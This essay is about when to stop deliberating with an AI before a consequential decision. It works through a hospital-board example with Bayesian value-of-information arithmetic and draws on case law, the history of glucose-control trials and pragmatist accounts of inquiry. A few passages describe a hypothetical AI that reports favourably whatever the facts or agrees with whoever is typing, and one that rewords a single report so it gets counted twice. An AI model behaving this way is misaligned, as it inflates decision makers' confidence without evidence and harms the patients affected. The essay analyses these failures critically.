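# When to stop deliberating with an AI before a consequential decision

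## What a stopping rule decides

A stopping rule determines, from what one has learned so far, whether to keep inquiring or to stop and decide. Anyone who works through a serious decision with an AI follows one, written down or not, because at some point the person stops asking questions and acts, declines or waits. Inquiry here means any effort to answer a question, by evidence, argument or calculation. Deliberation is inquiry aimed at a decision, here between people and an AI. The mathematics of stopping rules grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, which lets a researcher take observations one at a time and stop after any of them. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes the general problem as choosing when to act, given the observations to date, to maximize expected payoff or minimize expected cost.

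A stopping rule can use only what is known so far. "Stop after three reports" and "stop once the probability passes 0.9" are both stopping rules. "Stop right after the last report that would have changed our minds" is not, because nobody can tell which report that was until the later ones have come in.

A rule can meet this condition and still be crude. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), language models played a jury, and the experimenters ended each deliberation after three consecutive voting rounds without a changed vote, or at 150 turns. The paper treats a hung jury under this rule as a genuine impasse. That seems generous, because three rounds without a change may mean that the arguments have run out or only that the model rarely changes its vote, whatever the arguments. An instruction to be open-minded tripled the rate of vote changes in Llama-4-Scout but had no effect on the rate in GPT-4o,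 though each condition had only three runs.

### A hospital board and its reports

A hospital board must adopt or decline a new treatment protocol. Adopting is worth +100 if the protocol works and −100 if it harms. Declining is worth 0. The board starts out thinking that the protocol works with probability 0.6. It is deliberating with an AI, and each round yields one report, which is favourable with probability 0.8 if the protocol works and unfavourable with probability 0.8 if it harms. Each round also subtracts 4 from the payoff to account for the time, effort, money or opportunity lost to delay. The example assumes that each report errs independently of the others, which is a generous assumption because the AI may draw on the same literature more than once.

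The expected value of a choice is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Adopting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. This is greater than 0, so a board with no time left should adopt.

This board does have time. The 0.6 is its prior, the probability it gives the claim before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. Bayes' rule takes the board from one to the other. Out of 100 protocols like this one, 60 work, and 48 of those draw a favourable report. The other 40 harm, and 8 of those draw a favourable report by mistake. So of 56 favourable reports, 48 are right:

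P(works | favourable) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857

P(works | unfavourable) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273

Adopting has an expected value of about 71 at a probability of 0.857 and about −45 at 0.273, so the board should decline in the second case.

The whole process can be scored by its gross value, which is the expected quality of the final decision, or by its net value, which is that quality minus the costs of inquiry. A board that decides at once has a gross and a net value of 20. A board that buys one report and follows it has a gross value of 40 and a net value of 36 (worked out in the section "How much one more piece of information is worth"). Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, judge AI advice by gross value, on the grounds that outsiders see the decision while the effort is often private and hard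 to observe. Net value is the better standard for judging when to stop, because a board that ignored costs would never stop while any report might still improve the decision.

### Too early, too late and merely unlucky

Stopping too early means ending inquiry when continuing would have been worth more than it cost. A board that adopts at 0.6 without asking for a report stops too early, because it takes 20 when it could have had 36.

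Stopping too late means continuing after the expected benefit of inquiry has fallen below its cost. Suppose two favourable reports have raised the board's probability to 0.96. An unfavourable third would lower it to 0.857, and the board would still adopt. The third report alone cannot change the decision, and a run of unfavourable reports long enough to change it is too unlikely to justify the cost of continuing (see "Thresholds for stopping when evidence arrives in sequence" for the exact thresholds).

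Both definitions depend on what the board could have known at the time, which is deliberately broader than what it knew. A board that left a relevant report unread cannot plead ignorance of it, but it is not responsible for facts that nobody had yet.

Corporate law has drawn the same line. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Supreme Court of Delaware, 1985), shareholders sued the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, for approving its sale at $55 a share. The directors had met for two hours and heard a twenty-minute talk from the chairman. They had no valuation of the company, and none of them read the merger agreement before the chairman signed it. They defended the decision by citing the premium over the market price, which was about $38, and what they did and learned in the following four months. The court judged the original decision only on information "then reasonably available"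 to them. It also held that a premium without sound valuation information is not an adequate basis for calling a price fair.

(The case is a poor guide to what directors risk today. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* notes that Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies shield directors from such damages, and that a court would be unlikely to impose liability on these facts now. The courts seem to have changed how they apply the doctrine, though, and not the doctrine.)

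A bad outcome therefore does not prove that the board was wrong to stop. A board that adopts at 0.96 will adopt a harmful protocol one time in 25, having done nothing wrong. A board that adopts at 0.6 without asking anything will get a protocol that works six times in ten. If we compare only the successes, the careless board looks better, because it ends up with 100, while a board that asked first ends up with 92 after 8 is deducted for its two favourable reports.

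People judge decisions by their results even when they have everything they need to judge the decision itself. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a set of medical decisions, some identical except for how they turned out. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain, and his physician chooses a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students knew all the odds the physician knew, but on average they still rated decisions higher when the patient did well.

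In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people. Each participant saw only one ending and rated a decision made by either the physician or the patient. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, those who saw a success gave higher ratings.

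However, Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably infer something about it from the outcome. In the hospital example, suppose an outsider learns that a board adopted a protocol, and thinks it equally likely that the board was careful (adopting at 0.96) or careless (adopting at 0.6). Harm follows 4% of the careful adoptions and 40% of the careless ones. So after harm, the odds are ten to one that the board was careless, but after a success they are only 1.6 to one that it was careful.

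The outsider no longer needs to make these inferences once they can read what the board asked, what the reports contained and when the board stopped deliberating. The outcome then adds nothing to their assessment of the decision to stop, which is a decent reason to keep the transcript of a deliberation with an AI.

### High stakes and no easy way back

In this report, a decision is consequential when the stakes are high and it is hard to reverse. The stakes matter because they limit how much a report can be worth. If the board's payoffs were +1 and −1, no report costing 4 would be worth buying.

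How hard the decision is to reverse matters as much. Suppose the board could spot a harmful protocol within days and withdraw it, reducing the harm from 100 to 10. Adopting at 0.6 would then be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. Even a perfect answer would save only 0.4 × 10 = 4, which equals the value given up to get one imperfect report. The board should therefore adopt at once and learn by doing, even though the probabilities and the AI are the same as before.

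*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) analyzes the opposite case, an investment that nobody can undo. Under Bernanke's rule, an investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the board's original problem, the cost of delay is 4 and that product is 20, so the board should wait. A project can therefore have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

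The history of tight glucose control suggests that a hospital protocol is harder to reverse than it looks, even though a board can repeal it at its next meeting. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, trace the practice to a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit, where using insulin to hold blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL reduced deaths. In a second trial at the same centre, it reduced illness but not deaths. Professional bodies recommended the practice anyway, and hospitals adopted it. Several later trials failed to confirm the benefit, and in 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial, with 6,104 patients in 42 units, found that tight control increased mortality.

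*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) followed 353,464 admissions to 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. The share of patients under tight control, judged by the most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day, rose steadily after the first trial but did not change after NICE-SUGAR. Dangerously low readings did become less common, so NICE-SUGAR had some effect, but it did not reverse the practice.

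The best current evidence is less alarming than NICE-SUGAR, but it shows no survival benefit from tight control. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 20 trials and found that 27.3% of patients died under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control. Severe low blood sugar was more than three times as common under tight control.

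Hospitals that adopted tight glucose control early could see at the time how narrow the evidence was, so it is fair to criticize them for stopping too early, though not for missing a trial that came out in 2009. *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) noted that two prominent recommendations still rested largely on one trial in one surgical unit. Since adoption was also hard to reverse, waiting for a trial somewhere else looks quite valuable.

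### Who ends it, and by which exit

Who actually ends an inquiry is a separate question from when it should end, and it is not always the party with the formal power. Trans Union's directors voted, but the buyer had demanded an answer by Sunday evening, and the chairman had called the meeting a day ahead without telling most of them why. The buyer had largely invented the penalty for delay that the directors faced. According to the company's own forecast that summer, there was "sufficient time to fully develop our course of action", and the court found no emergency.

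The AI can change when inquiry should end, for instance by making reports cheaper, so that a longer inquiry is worthwhile. It can also change when inquiry does end without changing when it should. Suppose the board believes that the AI's reports are 95% accurate when they are really 80% accurate. After one favourable report, the board estimates the probability at 0.966 and stops, because at that probability even certainty would be worth less than 4 to it. The correct probability is 0.857, at which further inquiry was still worth slightly more than it cost.

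AI advice can lower gross value even when the decision maker trusts it exactly as much as it deserves. Chen and colleagues study decision makers who weigh AI advice perfectly and receive it before they start their own costly inquiry, like a clinician who sees a risk score and then chooses whether to order tests. They prove that such advice never lowers gross value on average when the world can be in only two states, as in the board's problem. With three states it can, because the advice may be decisive enough to stop an inquiry that would have improved the final decision. The board's example therefore favors the AI, and any loss of gross value in it must come from error or from somebody's incentives.

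After ending its inquiry, the board still has to choose what to do. It can adopt the protocol or decline it, and either way it normally ends with a settled belief, which it acts on and no longer treats as an open question. It can also suspend judgement and leave the question unanswered. Patients are then treated just as if the board had declined, because the protocol is not in use. But the board still regards the question as open, which has some value if a trial will report next year whether or not the board pays for it, and very little if nobody will look at the question again.

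The board can also hand the decision to someone else, such as a specialist committee. Or the adviser (the party that supplies information, here the AI) can hand it to the decision maker (the party that acts on the information). *BoardroomAI* (2026), a design for deliberation between a person and several AI agents, lets the system stop with a decision only when every hard constraint is resolved, every objection has been dealt with, and no mandatory question to the human remains open. Otherwise the system abstains or returns the decision unresolved. Only the human may put off a required value judgement. Whoever receives an unresolved decision must then decide when to stop deliberating, usually with less time left.

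## Settled belief as the end of inquiry: Peirce, James, Dewey and Levi

A board that finishes its inquiry normally reaches a settled belief. The American pragmatists, who from the 1870s explained ideas such as belief and truth by their role in action, described in detail how inquiry gets there. Charles Sanders Peirce, a chemist and logician, began this account with a magazine article in 1877. William James and John Dewey revised it in different ways, and Isaac Levi later expressed part of it mathematically.

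### Belief as a habit, doubt as an irritation

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), treats a belief as a habit that prepares a person to act in a certain way when the occasion comes, even if it prompts no action now. His example is the Assassins, the followers of the Old Man of the Mountain, who would rush to their deaths at his command because they believed that obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. Had they doubted this, they would not have obeyed.

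Doubt is an uneasy state that creates no such habit, and people struggle to escape it. Peirce calls this struggle inquiry. Inquiry starts with doubt and ends when the doubt ends, so he concludes that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion".

Peirce concludes from this that an inquiry requires "a real and living doubt", so writing down a question is not enough to start one. The inquiry can rest on premises that nobody actually doubts, even if someone could doubt them. He also concludes that further argument has no purpose once everyone is convinced.

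The first of these consequences matters a good deal when one party to the deliberation is an AI, which can produce fifty objections to a treatment protocol in a few seconds. On Peirce's account, an objection starts a new inquiry only if it makes someone on the board unsure what to do. The last consequence amounts to a rule to stop when nobody doubts any more. A board could follow this rule, since people can usually tell whether they are in doubt. But the rule is worrying, because Peirce also says that a firm belief satisfies us entirely, "whether the belief be true or false".

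### Four ways to settle an opinion

If all we want is a settled belief, we could pick any answer we like and repeat it to ourselves. Peirce calls this the method of tenacity. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce grants that tenacity brings peace of mind, and he thinks it would be impertinent to call a man who uses it irrational, since he never proposed to be rational. But the man lives among other people, and sooner or later he notices that their opinions are as good as his own and loses confidence in his belief.

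The problem then is how to fix belief in a whole community, and the method of authority does this by force. An institution teaches the correct doctrine, keeps people ignorant of alternatives and punishes dissent. Peirce rates this method far above tenacity, and concedes that official creeds change too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. A few people will also see that people in other countries and other centuries have believed quite different things, and that they hold their own views only because of where they happened to grow up.

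Under the a priori method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which Peirce says means whatever they find themselves inclined to believe. Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Peirce thinks this method is more respectable than the other two but has failed more obviously, because it makes inquiry resemble the development of taste, and tastes change. A hospital board should probably worry about this method most, because intelligent people talking to a fluent AI can all come to find a view reasonable without learning any new facts about the protocol.

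Under the method of science, what we come to believe depends on something outside the conversation. The method assumes that real things have properties that do not depend on what anyone thinks of them, and that anyone who investigates them for long enough will reach the same conclusion. Peirce adds that it is the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly. If a tenacious man thinks he must avoid newspapers, then by the standards of tenacity he must, but a scientist can follow rules that further investigation would condemn. Only the method of science therefore leaves room for the criticism that the board stopped too early, because under the other three there is nothing to criticize once opinion is settled.

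### Why not settle for comfort?

The main objection, which Aikin and Talisse credit to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is that Peirce contradicts himself by saying both that inquiry aims only at settling opinion and that science is the best method. Science is always ready to unsettle opinion, and it does not bring the "great peace of mind" that tenacity does.

Peirce's official answer is that the other methods do not last. This psychological claim is not very secure, and Morgan's *What is, according to Peirce, the method of science?* sets out the case against it. Murray Murphey, a historian of Peirce's thought, pointed out that a single worldwide authority would leave nobody to disagree with. Cheryl Misak, a philosopher who has written widely on Peirce, adds that meeting disagreement often produces no doubt. For example, someone who has checked a sum carefully does not waver because a friend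 got a different answer. An authority could also prepare people for disagreement by teaching them that every contrary belief is false. American intensive care units kept using tight glucose control after the NICE-SUGAR trial's results went against it, without anyone having to censor the trial.

Misak defends Peirce by arguing that tenacity and authority do not fix *beliefs*. On this view, a genuine belief responds to evidence, and brainwashing produces some other mental state. But a brainwashed person still holds the proposition true and acts on it, which looks a lot like believing it. Morgan answers with the pragmatist theory of belief, in which believing that a lump of clay is soft means expecting it to change shape if squeezed. Experience can test such expectations, so Morgan concludes that beliefs must be sensitive to evidence. This answer falls short because it shows that evidence could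 bear on the belief, but not that the believer will ever test it.

Aikin and Talisse read Peirce's essay as being about epistemic agency, or how people manage their own believing, rather than the state of mind at the end of an inquiry. On their reading, the inquirer's settled commitment is to the method of science, which Peirce says a person should love and reverence like a bride, while any particular belief the method produces stays open to revision. They think Scheffler was wrong to look for something settled in the inquirer's final state of mind.

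That seems right but incomplete. Peirce also argues in the essay that some people, on seeing that something "extraneous to the facts" determined a belief, will not merely admit that it is doubtful but really doubt it, "so that it ceases to be a belief". Tenacity therefore works only as long as people do not examine how they formed their opinions, whereas beliefs reached by science can survive that examination. Peirce described the essay in much this way in a 1906 passage reprinted in *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method* (2006). He said that the idea of truth is not there at the start but develops through experience, as people move from wilful belief to authority, then to a ferment of ideas, and finally to a reality that forces itself on them.

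Peirce knew this would not persuade someone who does not mind where their beliefs come from. He says that a man who keeps all disturbing facts out of view may well be happy, and Peirce sees nothing to say against his doing so. But the board's position is different, because the patients bear the loss if the protocol harms them, and that loss is 100 however calm the board feels.

### Science can wait and a board cannot

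In 1898 Peirce said that belief, properly so called, "has no place in science at all", which seems to contradict the idea that inquiry ends in settled belief. Migotti (2005), in *The Key to Peirce's View of the Role of Belief*, explains the remark by distinguishing two ways of holding a proposition true. A scientist who accepts a result adds it to a list of working premises, risks nothing on it, and will drop it when experience goes against it. Someone who holds a proposition true in practical matters stakes something on it. Peirce thinks we sometimes cannot avoid staking something on a proposition, and should not try to, but that doing so in science "amounts simply to not wishing to learn".

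Misak objects that scientists obviously do believe that the earth goes round the sun. Migotti replies that the thesis is about what it takes to inquire, not about everything scientists think. He imagines two colleagues of a man suspected of embezzlement, one of whom has staked his career on the man's innocence and the other on his guilt. Either may turn out to be right, but neither is fit to investigate, because neither accepts that there is anything to find out.

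A hospital board has to take both attitudes in turn. It should hold its view of the protocol provisionally while it questions the AI, and it commits patients to the protocol when it adopts it. Inquiry can fail if someone commits first. For example, a chief physician who has already promised the new protocol to the staff can hear any number of reports without considering whether the protocol is right.

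Peirce offers less guidance for urgent decisions. In a 1901 paper on ancient history, he remarked that the reasoning of a person who needs a basis for present action "has to be hastily performed", but that its accurate theory is far harder than the theory of scientific procedure, and he did not supply it. In the 1898 lectures he recommended instinct and sentiment over reasoning on vital questions. That sounds uncomfortably like the a priori method, and Gava, in *Peirce on vital matters and the scientific method*, counts this "no science in vital matters" thesis among the puzzling claims that any reading of the lectures must make sense of.

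### The economy of research

Peirce did have a theory of how much inquiry is worth paying for, though he meant it for science. In 1879 he published a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that it may be the first piece of modern scientific research in all of economics. (Cournot, who was using calculus on monopolies forty years earlier, might have objected.)

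The note starts from the probable error of a result, *r*, which measures how far off the result is likely to be. Its precision is *s* = 1/*r*. A little more work reduces *r* slightly, which has some use, and raises *s* slightly, which has some cost. Peirce calls the ratio of the two the economic urgency of the question:

urgency = (use of a small reduction in *r*) / (cost of the matching increase in *s*)

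Peirce's rule is to work on the most urgent question first. That question becomes less urgent as the work goes on. When it is only as urgent as the next question, the researcher should work on both, keeping them equally urgent, then add a third when they reach its level, and so on until the budget runs out. Economics students now learn the same rule for dividing any budget, which is to spend so that the last dollar does as much good in one place as in another.

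Peirce also worked out how fast urgency falls. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. Under his assumptions about use and cost, the urgency is proportional to

*r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²)

where *a* is a constant. When *r* is large compared with √*a*, this behaves like *r*³, and when *r* is small, like *r*⁴. Halving the error therefore divides the urgency of further work by somewhere between eight and sixteen. Early inquiry is cheap and valuable, and late inquiry is neither. Peirce's illustration is William Wollaston, who made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray when chemistry was young, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own day could not match them.

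Two qualifications in the note apply directly to questioning an AI. First, the square-root law assumes that observations have independent errors. Peirce says that errors usually are not independent, and that precision then costs more. Second, any one method has a constant error, *R*, as well as an accidental one, *ρ*, so *n* observations leave a probable error of √(*R*² + *ρ*²/*n*). Repetition shrinks only the second term. If *R* is 3 and *ρ* is 4, one observation leaves an error of 5, sixteen leave about 3.2, and a million leave about 3. A board that asks the same model the same question sixteen times therefore removes much of the accidental error but does not reduce the constant error.

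Precision about one part of a question is also worth little when another part is a guess. In his passage on *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls the humorist John Phoenix's survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores. The surveyors measured one part of the distance, at great expense, to "a transcendental precision" and used a driver's guess for the rest. A board can easily make the same mistake with an AI if it refines the expected reduction in deaths to a decimal place before anyone has asked whether the night shift has enough nurses to run the protocol.

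The note divides a fixed budget among questions, so it does not directly say when to stop altogether. The extension is simple enough, though: stop when the urgency of the question falls below that of the next best use of the time. Peirce goes some way towards this in a later passage on the *Economy of Research*, where he observes that it sometimes does not pay to get any information on a subject at all. (How to calculate what a report is worth is a later topic.)

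### When waiting is itself a choice

William James, Peirce's friend, took the urgent case much more seriously than Peirce did. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he argued against the mathematician W. K. Clifford's view that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and an option is forced when there is no third possibility. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without it is not forced, because one can stay indoors, but the choice between accepting a truth and going without it is forced, because a person who refuses to choose goes without it.

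James argues that refusing to decide in a forced option carries its own risk, that of losing the truth. Someone who waits for proof has chosen that risk over the risk of error. James says that we have two separate aims, to believe truth and to avoid error, and that a person who cares only about avoiding error can do so perfectly by never believing anything.

In the board's problem, for example, suppose the AI has no further reports to give, nobody else is studying the question, and the board's probability is 0.6. Suspending judgement indefinitely is then worth 0, the same as declining, while adopting is worth 20. A board that suspends judgement to keep an open mind therefore gives up 20.

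But James allows belief ahead of the evidence in fewer cases than people often suppose. The options must be live, forced and momentous, and the evidence must be unable to decide between them. The board's original question fails the last condition because the board can buy a fairly good report for 4. James thought that in science, and in most human affairs, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none. He made an exception for law courts, which must decide on the best evidence available at the time.

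People can also easily mistake an option for a forced one, as the directors of Trans Union did. In the long run they must either adopt the protocol or not, but when the choice is presented as "adopt it this afternoon or never", they can usually decide later. So before anyone uses James's argument to justify stopping, they have to check whether the option is forced now and what they would lose by waiting another week.

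### Dewey: the situation has to change

Peirce located doubt in the inquirer, but John Dewey, in *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), located it in the situation. We doubt because something in our circumstances is confused, conflicting or incomplete, and inquiry is the controlled transformation of that unsettled situation into a settled one. Dewey considered doubt that nothing in the situation provokes a medical problem. Someone who talks themselves out of a doubt while the situation stays the same has not finished inquiring. *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* (2017) quotes him as saying that inquiry ends "in the institution of conditions which remove need for doubt".

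The word "need" separates this from Peirce's 1877 rule. A sedative removes doubt, but the need for doubt remains when the sedative wears off.

Dewey's standard is harder for the hospital board to meet than a probability. A board at 0.96 has good reason to think the protocol works, but it may not know which patients to exclude, who will watch for side effects, or what a nurse should do if a reading looks wrong overnight. Dewey would say the situation is still unsettled and that these questions belong to the same inquiry. An AI can help with all of them, but someone in the hospital has to make the arrangements.

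Bertrand Russell complained that Dewey's definition of inquiry was far too broad, since a drill sergeant who turns raw recruits into a regiment, or a bricklayer with a heap of bricks, would count as inquiring. This is a fair objection to the definition, but a weaker one to the idea that an inquiry has stopped too early if it leaves the situation just as confused as before.

Dewey also preferred the term "warranted assertibility" to "belief" or even "knowledge" for the result of an inquiry. He meant that the inquiry has given people the right to assert the conclusion and to use it in later inquiries, which may revise it. Later philosophers proposed more demanding standards. As *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* recounts, Hilary Putnam in 1981 linked truth to what we would agree on under ideal conditions, and Crispin Wright asked whether a claim would stay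 warranted however much our information grew. These may be good accounts of truth, but a board could not use them to decide when to stop, because they depend on reports it has not received. A stopping rule can use only the inquiry so far, which is all that Dewey's standard requires.

### Levi: what a belief costs and what it buys

James had said that we want both to believe truths and to avoid error, and that these aims conflict. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, turned this trade-off into a calculation, beginning with *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Levi starts from full belief, which is much stronger than thinking something very likely. Someone who fully believes a claim does not treat its falsehood as a serious possibility, and so gives the claim probability 1 in every calculation that follows.

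Why would anyone take that step? Levi's answer is that people want information, and that they get it by ruling possibilities out. The price is the risk of importing an error. For each answer *h* that an inquirer might accept, his rule comes down to the score

*P*(*h*) − *q* × *M*(*h*)

*P*(*h*) is the probability that *h* is true. *M*(*h*) is high when *h* is uninformative. An answer that rules out nothing has an *M* of 1, and if "the protocol works" and "the protocol harms" are equally informative, each has an *M* of ½. The inquirer's boldness is *q*, a number between 0 and 1. The inquirer accepts the answer with the highest score.

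Suspending judgement means accepting only "it works or it harms", which is certainly true but uninformative, and so scores 1 − *q*. Accepting "it works" scores *P* − *q*/2, which is higher when the probability of harm is less than *q*/2. At the board's starting probability of 0.6 that it works, accepting this would require a *q* above 0.8, which is reckless. The threshold falls to about 0.29 after one favourable report and 0.08 after two. A fairly cautious board with a *q* of 0.2 would therefore suspend judgement after the first favourable report and settle its belief after the second.

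None of this uses the 100s or the 4s, because Levi separates what to believe from what to do. A board can therefore act without believing. At 0.857 it could adopt the protocol because adopting has an expected value of 71, and still treat "it harms" as a live possibility to watch for. This is often sensible, but Peirce's 1877 position rules it out, because he treats acting on an opinion as nearly the same as having settled it.

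Once the board fully believes there is no harm, it assigns harm a probability of 0, and no report can raise that probability. The board must then judge further inquiry into the question worthless, however cheap the reports become. Levi accepted this. He held that we should treat our present full beliefs as infallible, but also as open to correction later if we have a good enough reason to reopen the question (a later section covers what counts as one).

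Levi described a second route to full belief, which he called routine expansion. A person decides in advance to trust a source and then believes whatever it reports without weighing the possible answers, as people do with their eyes or a good reference book. Many people now treat an AI the same way. Such a belief is justified only by how reliable the source was already known to be for questions of that kind.

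### Doubt answered and doubt quieted

These four disagree about what a settled belief is, but they all give grounds for distinguishing an inquiry that has answered a doubt from one that has only made it go away. The difference shows up in the board's arithmetic. Suppose the AI would have given a favourable report whether the protocol worked or not. Such a report is as likely in one case as in the other, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability exactly where it was:

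P(works | favourable) = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

A board that mistakes it for a real report will think the probability has risen to 0.857, and its doubt will shrink as much as if it had learned something. But the probability is still 0.6, so adopting has a gross value of 20 and a net value of 16, whereas a real report would have given the board a net value of 36. Something similar happens when the AI rewords one real favourable report and the board counts it twice. The board then believes the probability is 0.96, when its evidence supports only 0.857.

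Peirce's useful question is whether the board would keep its belief if it learned how the belief had come about. It would keep a belief based on two independent trials the AI had found, but not one based on the AI's tendency to agree with whoever is typing. Nobody can detect this difference by asking the board how sure it feels.

Niz (2025), in *La relevancia de "La fijación de la creencia" de Charles Sanders Peirce*, applies Peirce's four methods of fixing belief to current technology, including AI. The most interesting claim concerns tenacity, which Peirce expected social life to wear down. Niz argues that recommendation algorithms now surround people with others who agree with them, so the "social impulse" can keep a belief in place. Niz matches authority to the habit of treating a computer's output as beyond contradiction. The other pairings are weaker. Niz links the a priori method to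 algorithmic bias, such as translation software that makes doctors male and nurses female, but a systematic error in a program is not much like a person adopting what they find agreeable to reason.

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) is more useful, because it examines how scientists rely on generative models that are known to hallucinate. Drawing on Dewey's idea of "making sure", it argues that they turn what they already know about a subject into procedures for filtering and qualifying the model's output. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, attaches a confidence score to its predictions, and biologists interpret the scores using what they know about regions of proteins that have no fixed shape. Forecasters similarly use what they know about the atmosphere to qualify individual forecasts from SEEDS, a generative weather model.

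*From Hallucination to Reliability* warns that, by the same argument, it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around a generative model when nobody has comparable knowledge of the subject. A board considering a new kind of treatment could be in that position. Asking the AI more questions might well reassure the members, but they would need a trial to resolve their doubt.

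## When a settled question may be reopened

Suppose the hospital board has received two favourable reports, thinks with probability 0.96 that the protocol works, and has adopted it. A week later, one member asks to deliberate again but has no new report. Should the board agree? Philosophers have recently debated questions like this. They call rules about how to inquire "zetetic" norms, from the Greek for seeking, to distinguish them from rules about what to believe.

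### Asking what you already believe

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, imagines that the fictional detective Inspector Morse has shot a doctor and then has to investigate the murder. He questions witnesses and takes notes, but he is only pretending to inquire, because he knows who did it. In another version, an enemy has planted false memories, so Morse wrongly believes he is the killer. Friedman thinks this Morse is not inquiring either. Inquiry requires a questioning attitude, such as curiosity or wondering, and someone convinced of an answer cannot sensibly wonder what it is.

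Friedman concludes that one ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. This norm allows a board that believes in its protocol to look into it again if it first suspends that belief, but does not settle whether the board should do so. The board may also collect evidence just to persuade a stubborn colleague, since it is not then trying to find out whether the protocol works. So it can answer the doubting member at length without reopening the question.

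Friedman mentions in a footnote that people who already hold a view tend to accept evidence for it and explain away the rest. This is probably the most practical argument for the norm of dropping a belief before reopening the question, though briefly suspending judgement may not break the habit.

Friedman also argues that a high probability is not a belief. If someone tosses four fair coins out of sight, the probability that at least one landed tails is 0.9375, but it is still reasonable to wonder whether all four landed heads. So a board that only assigns a probability of 0.96 to the protocol has not settled the question in Friedman's sense. The board may have stopped working on the question, which Friedman calls being "at rest", and it can start again without giving up a belief.

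### Going back to check the stove

You turn off the stove after breakfast, but on your way out you wonder whether you did, so you go back and look at the dial. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, thinks this is fine, even if you knew the stove was off. On this account, you believed it was off, suspended judgement at the door, and believed it again after looking, and the same evidence can justify either believing or suspending judgement.

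But then you feel the burner, ring a neighbour, and ring a friend to check on the neighbour. Each check adds evidence, but Friedman thinks there is something wrong with this beyond the obvious waste of time. At some point the evidence becomes too good to justify suspending judgement, and checking again requires suspending judgement. (Someone having lunch with their mother cannot reasonably be agnostic about where she is.) Friedman does not say exactly where this point lies. Knowing is not enough to reach it, and Friedman tentatively suggests that people reach it when they are fully aware that they know.

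Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can check what they know without ceasing to know it. A student who gets *x* = 15 in an algebra exam puts 15 back into the equation and becomes more confident of an answer they already knew. Biologists who have seen dense bodies in blood platelets through a light microscope look again with an electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process and so guards against different errors. People also check to make a belief harder to shake later, or to find out whether they really know. They can have all these aims and still know, unless knowledge requires something like complete certainty, and by that standard we would know hardly anything.

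Friedman and Woodard both appeal to how people talk. "I know I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds confused, while "I know I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sounds fine. Woodard infers that checking is a kind of inquiry that does not involve wondering. Friedman could reply that the checker is asking a related question instead, such as whether there is more evidence. But the algebra student seems to be asking whether *x* is 15, which makes that reply hard to believe in her case.

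Woodard also compares two students who know the same answers, one of whom has ten minutes left to check them. If checking means giving up the belief, the student who checks knows less during those ten minutes than the one who ran out of time. This would matter little in an exam, but it matters more in a hospital already using the protocol, because nurses have to treat patients while the board checks, and a suspended belief gives them little guidance. Friedman's board could still act on its probability of 0.96 in the meantime, though, so the two views differ less in practice than in theory.

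In a chapter called *Inquiry*, Brian Weatherson also rejects Friedman's norm. He thinks the essential thing about a belief is that people are willing to start new inquiries from it, not that it ends old ones. On this view, the board could plan its night shifts on the assumption that the protocol works while a subcommittee rereads the reports.

Saying that inquiry ends at knowledge is also risky. Brown points out in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* that someone who knows the answer would then seem to have grounds for declining further evidence, since they already have the knowledge they wanted and misleading evidence could make them lose it. People who only *think* they know would follow the same advice. Hospitals that were sure about tight glucose control could have used this reasoning to ignore the NICE-SUGAR trial.

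According to Woodard, Arianna Falbo holds that inquiry aims at epistemic improvement in general. Knowledge is only one kind of improvement, so people may stop inquiring before they reach it or continue afterwards. But almost any belief could have better support, so on this view people could reopen nearly any question. Any limit on reopening questions has to depend on how much the improvement is worth.

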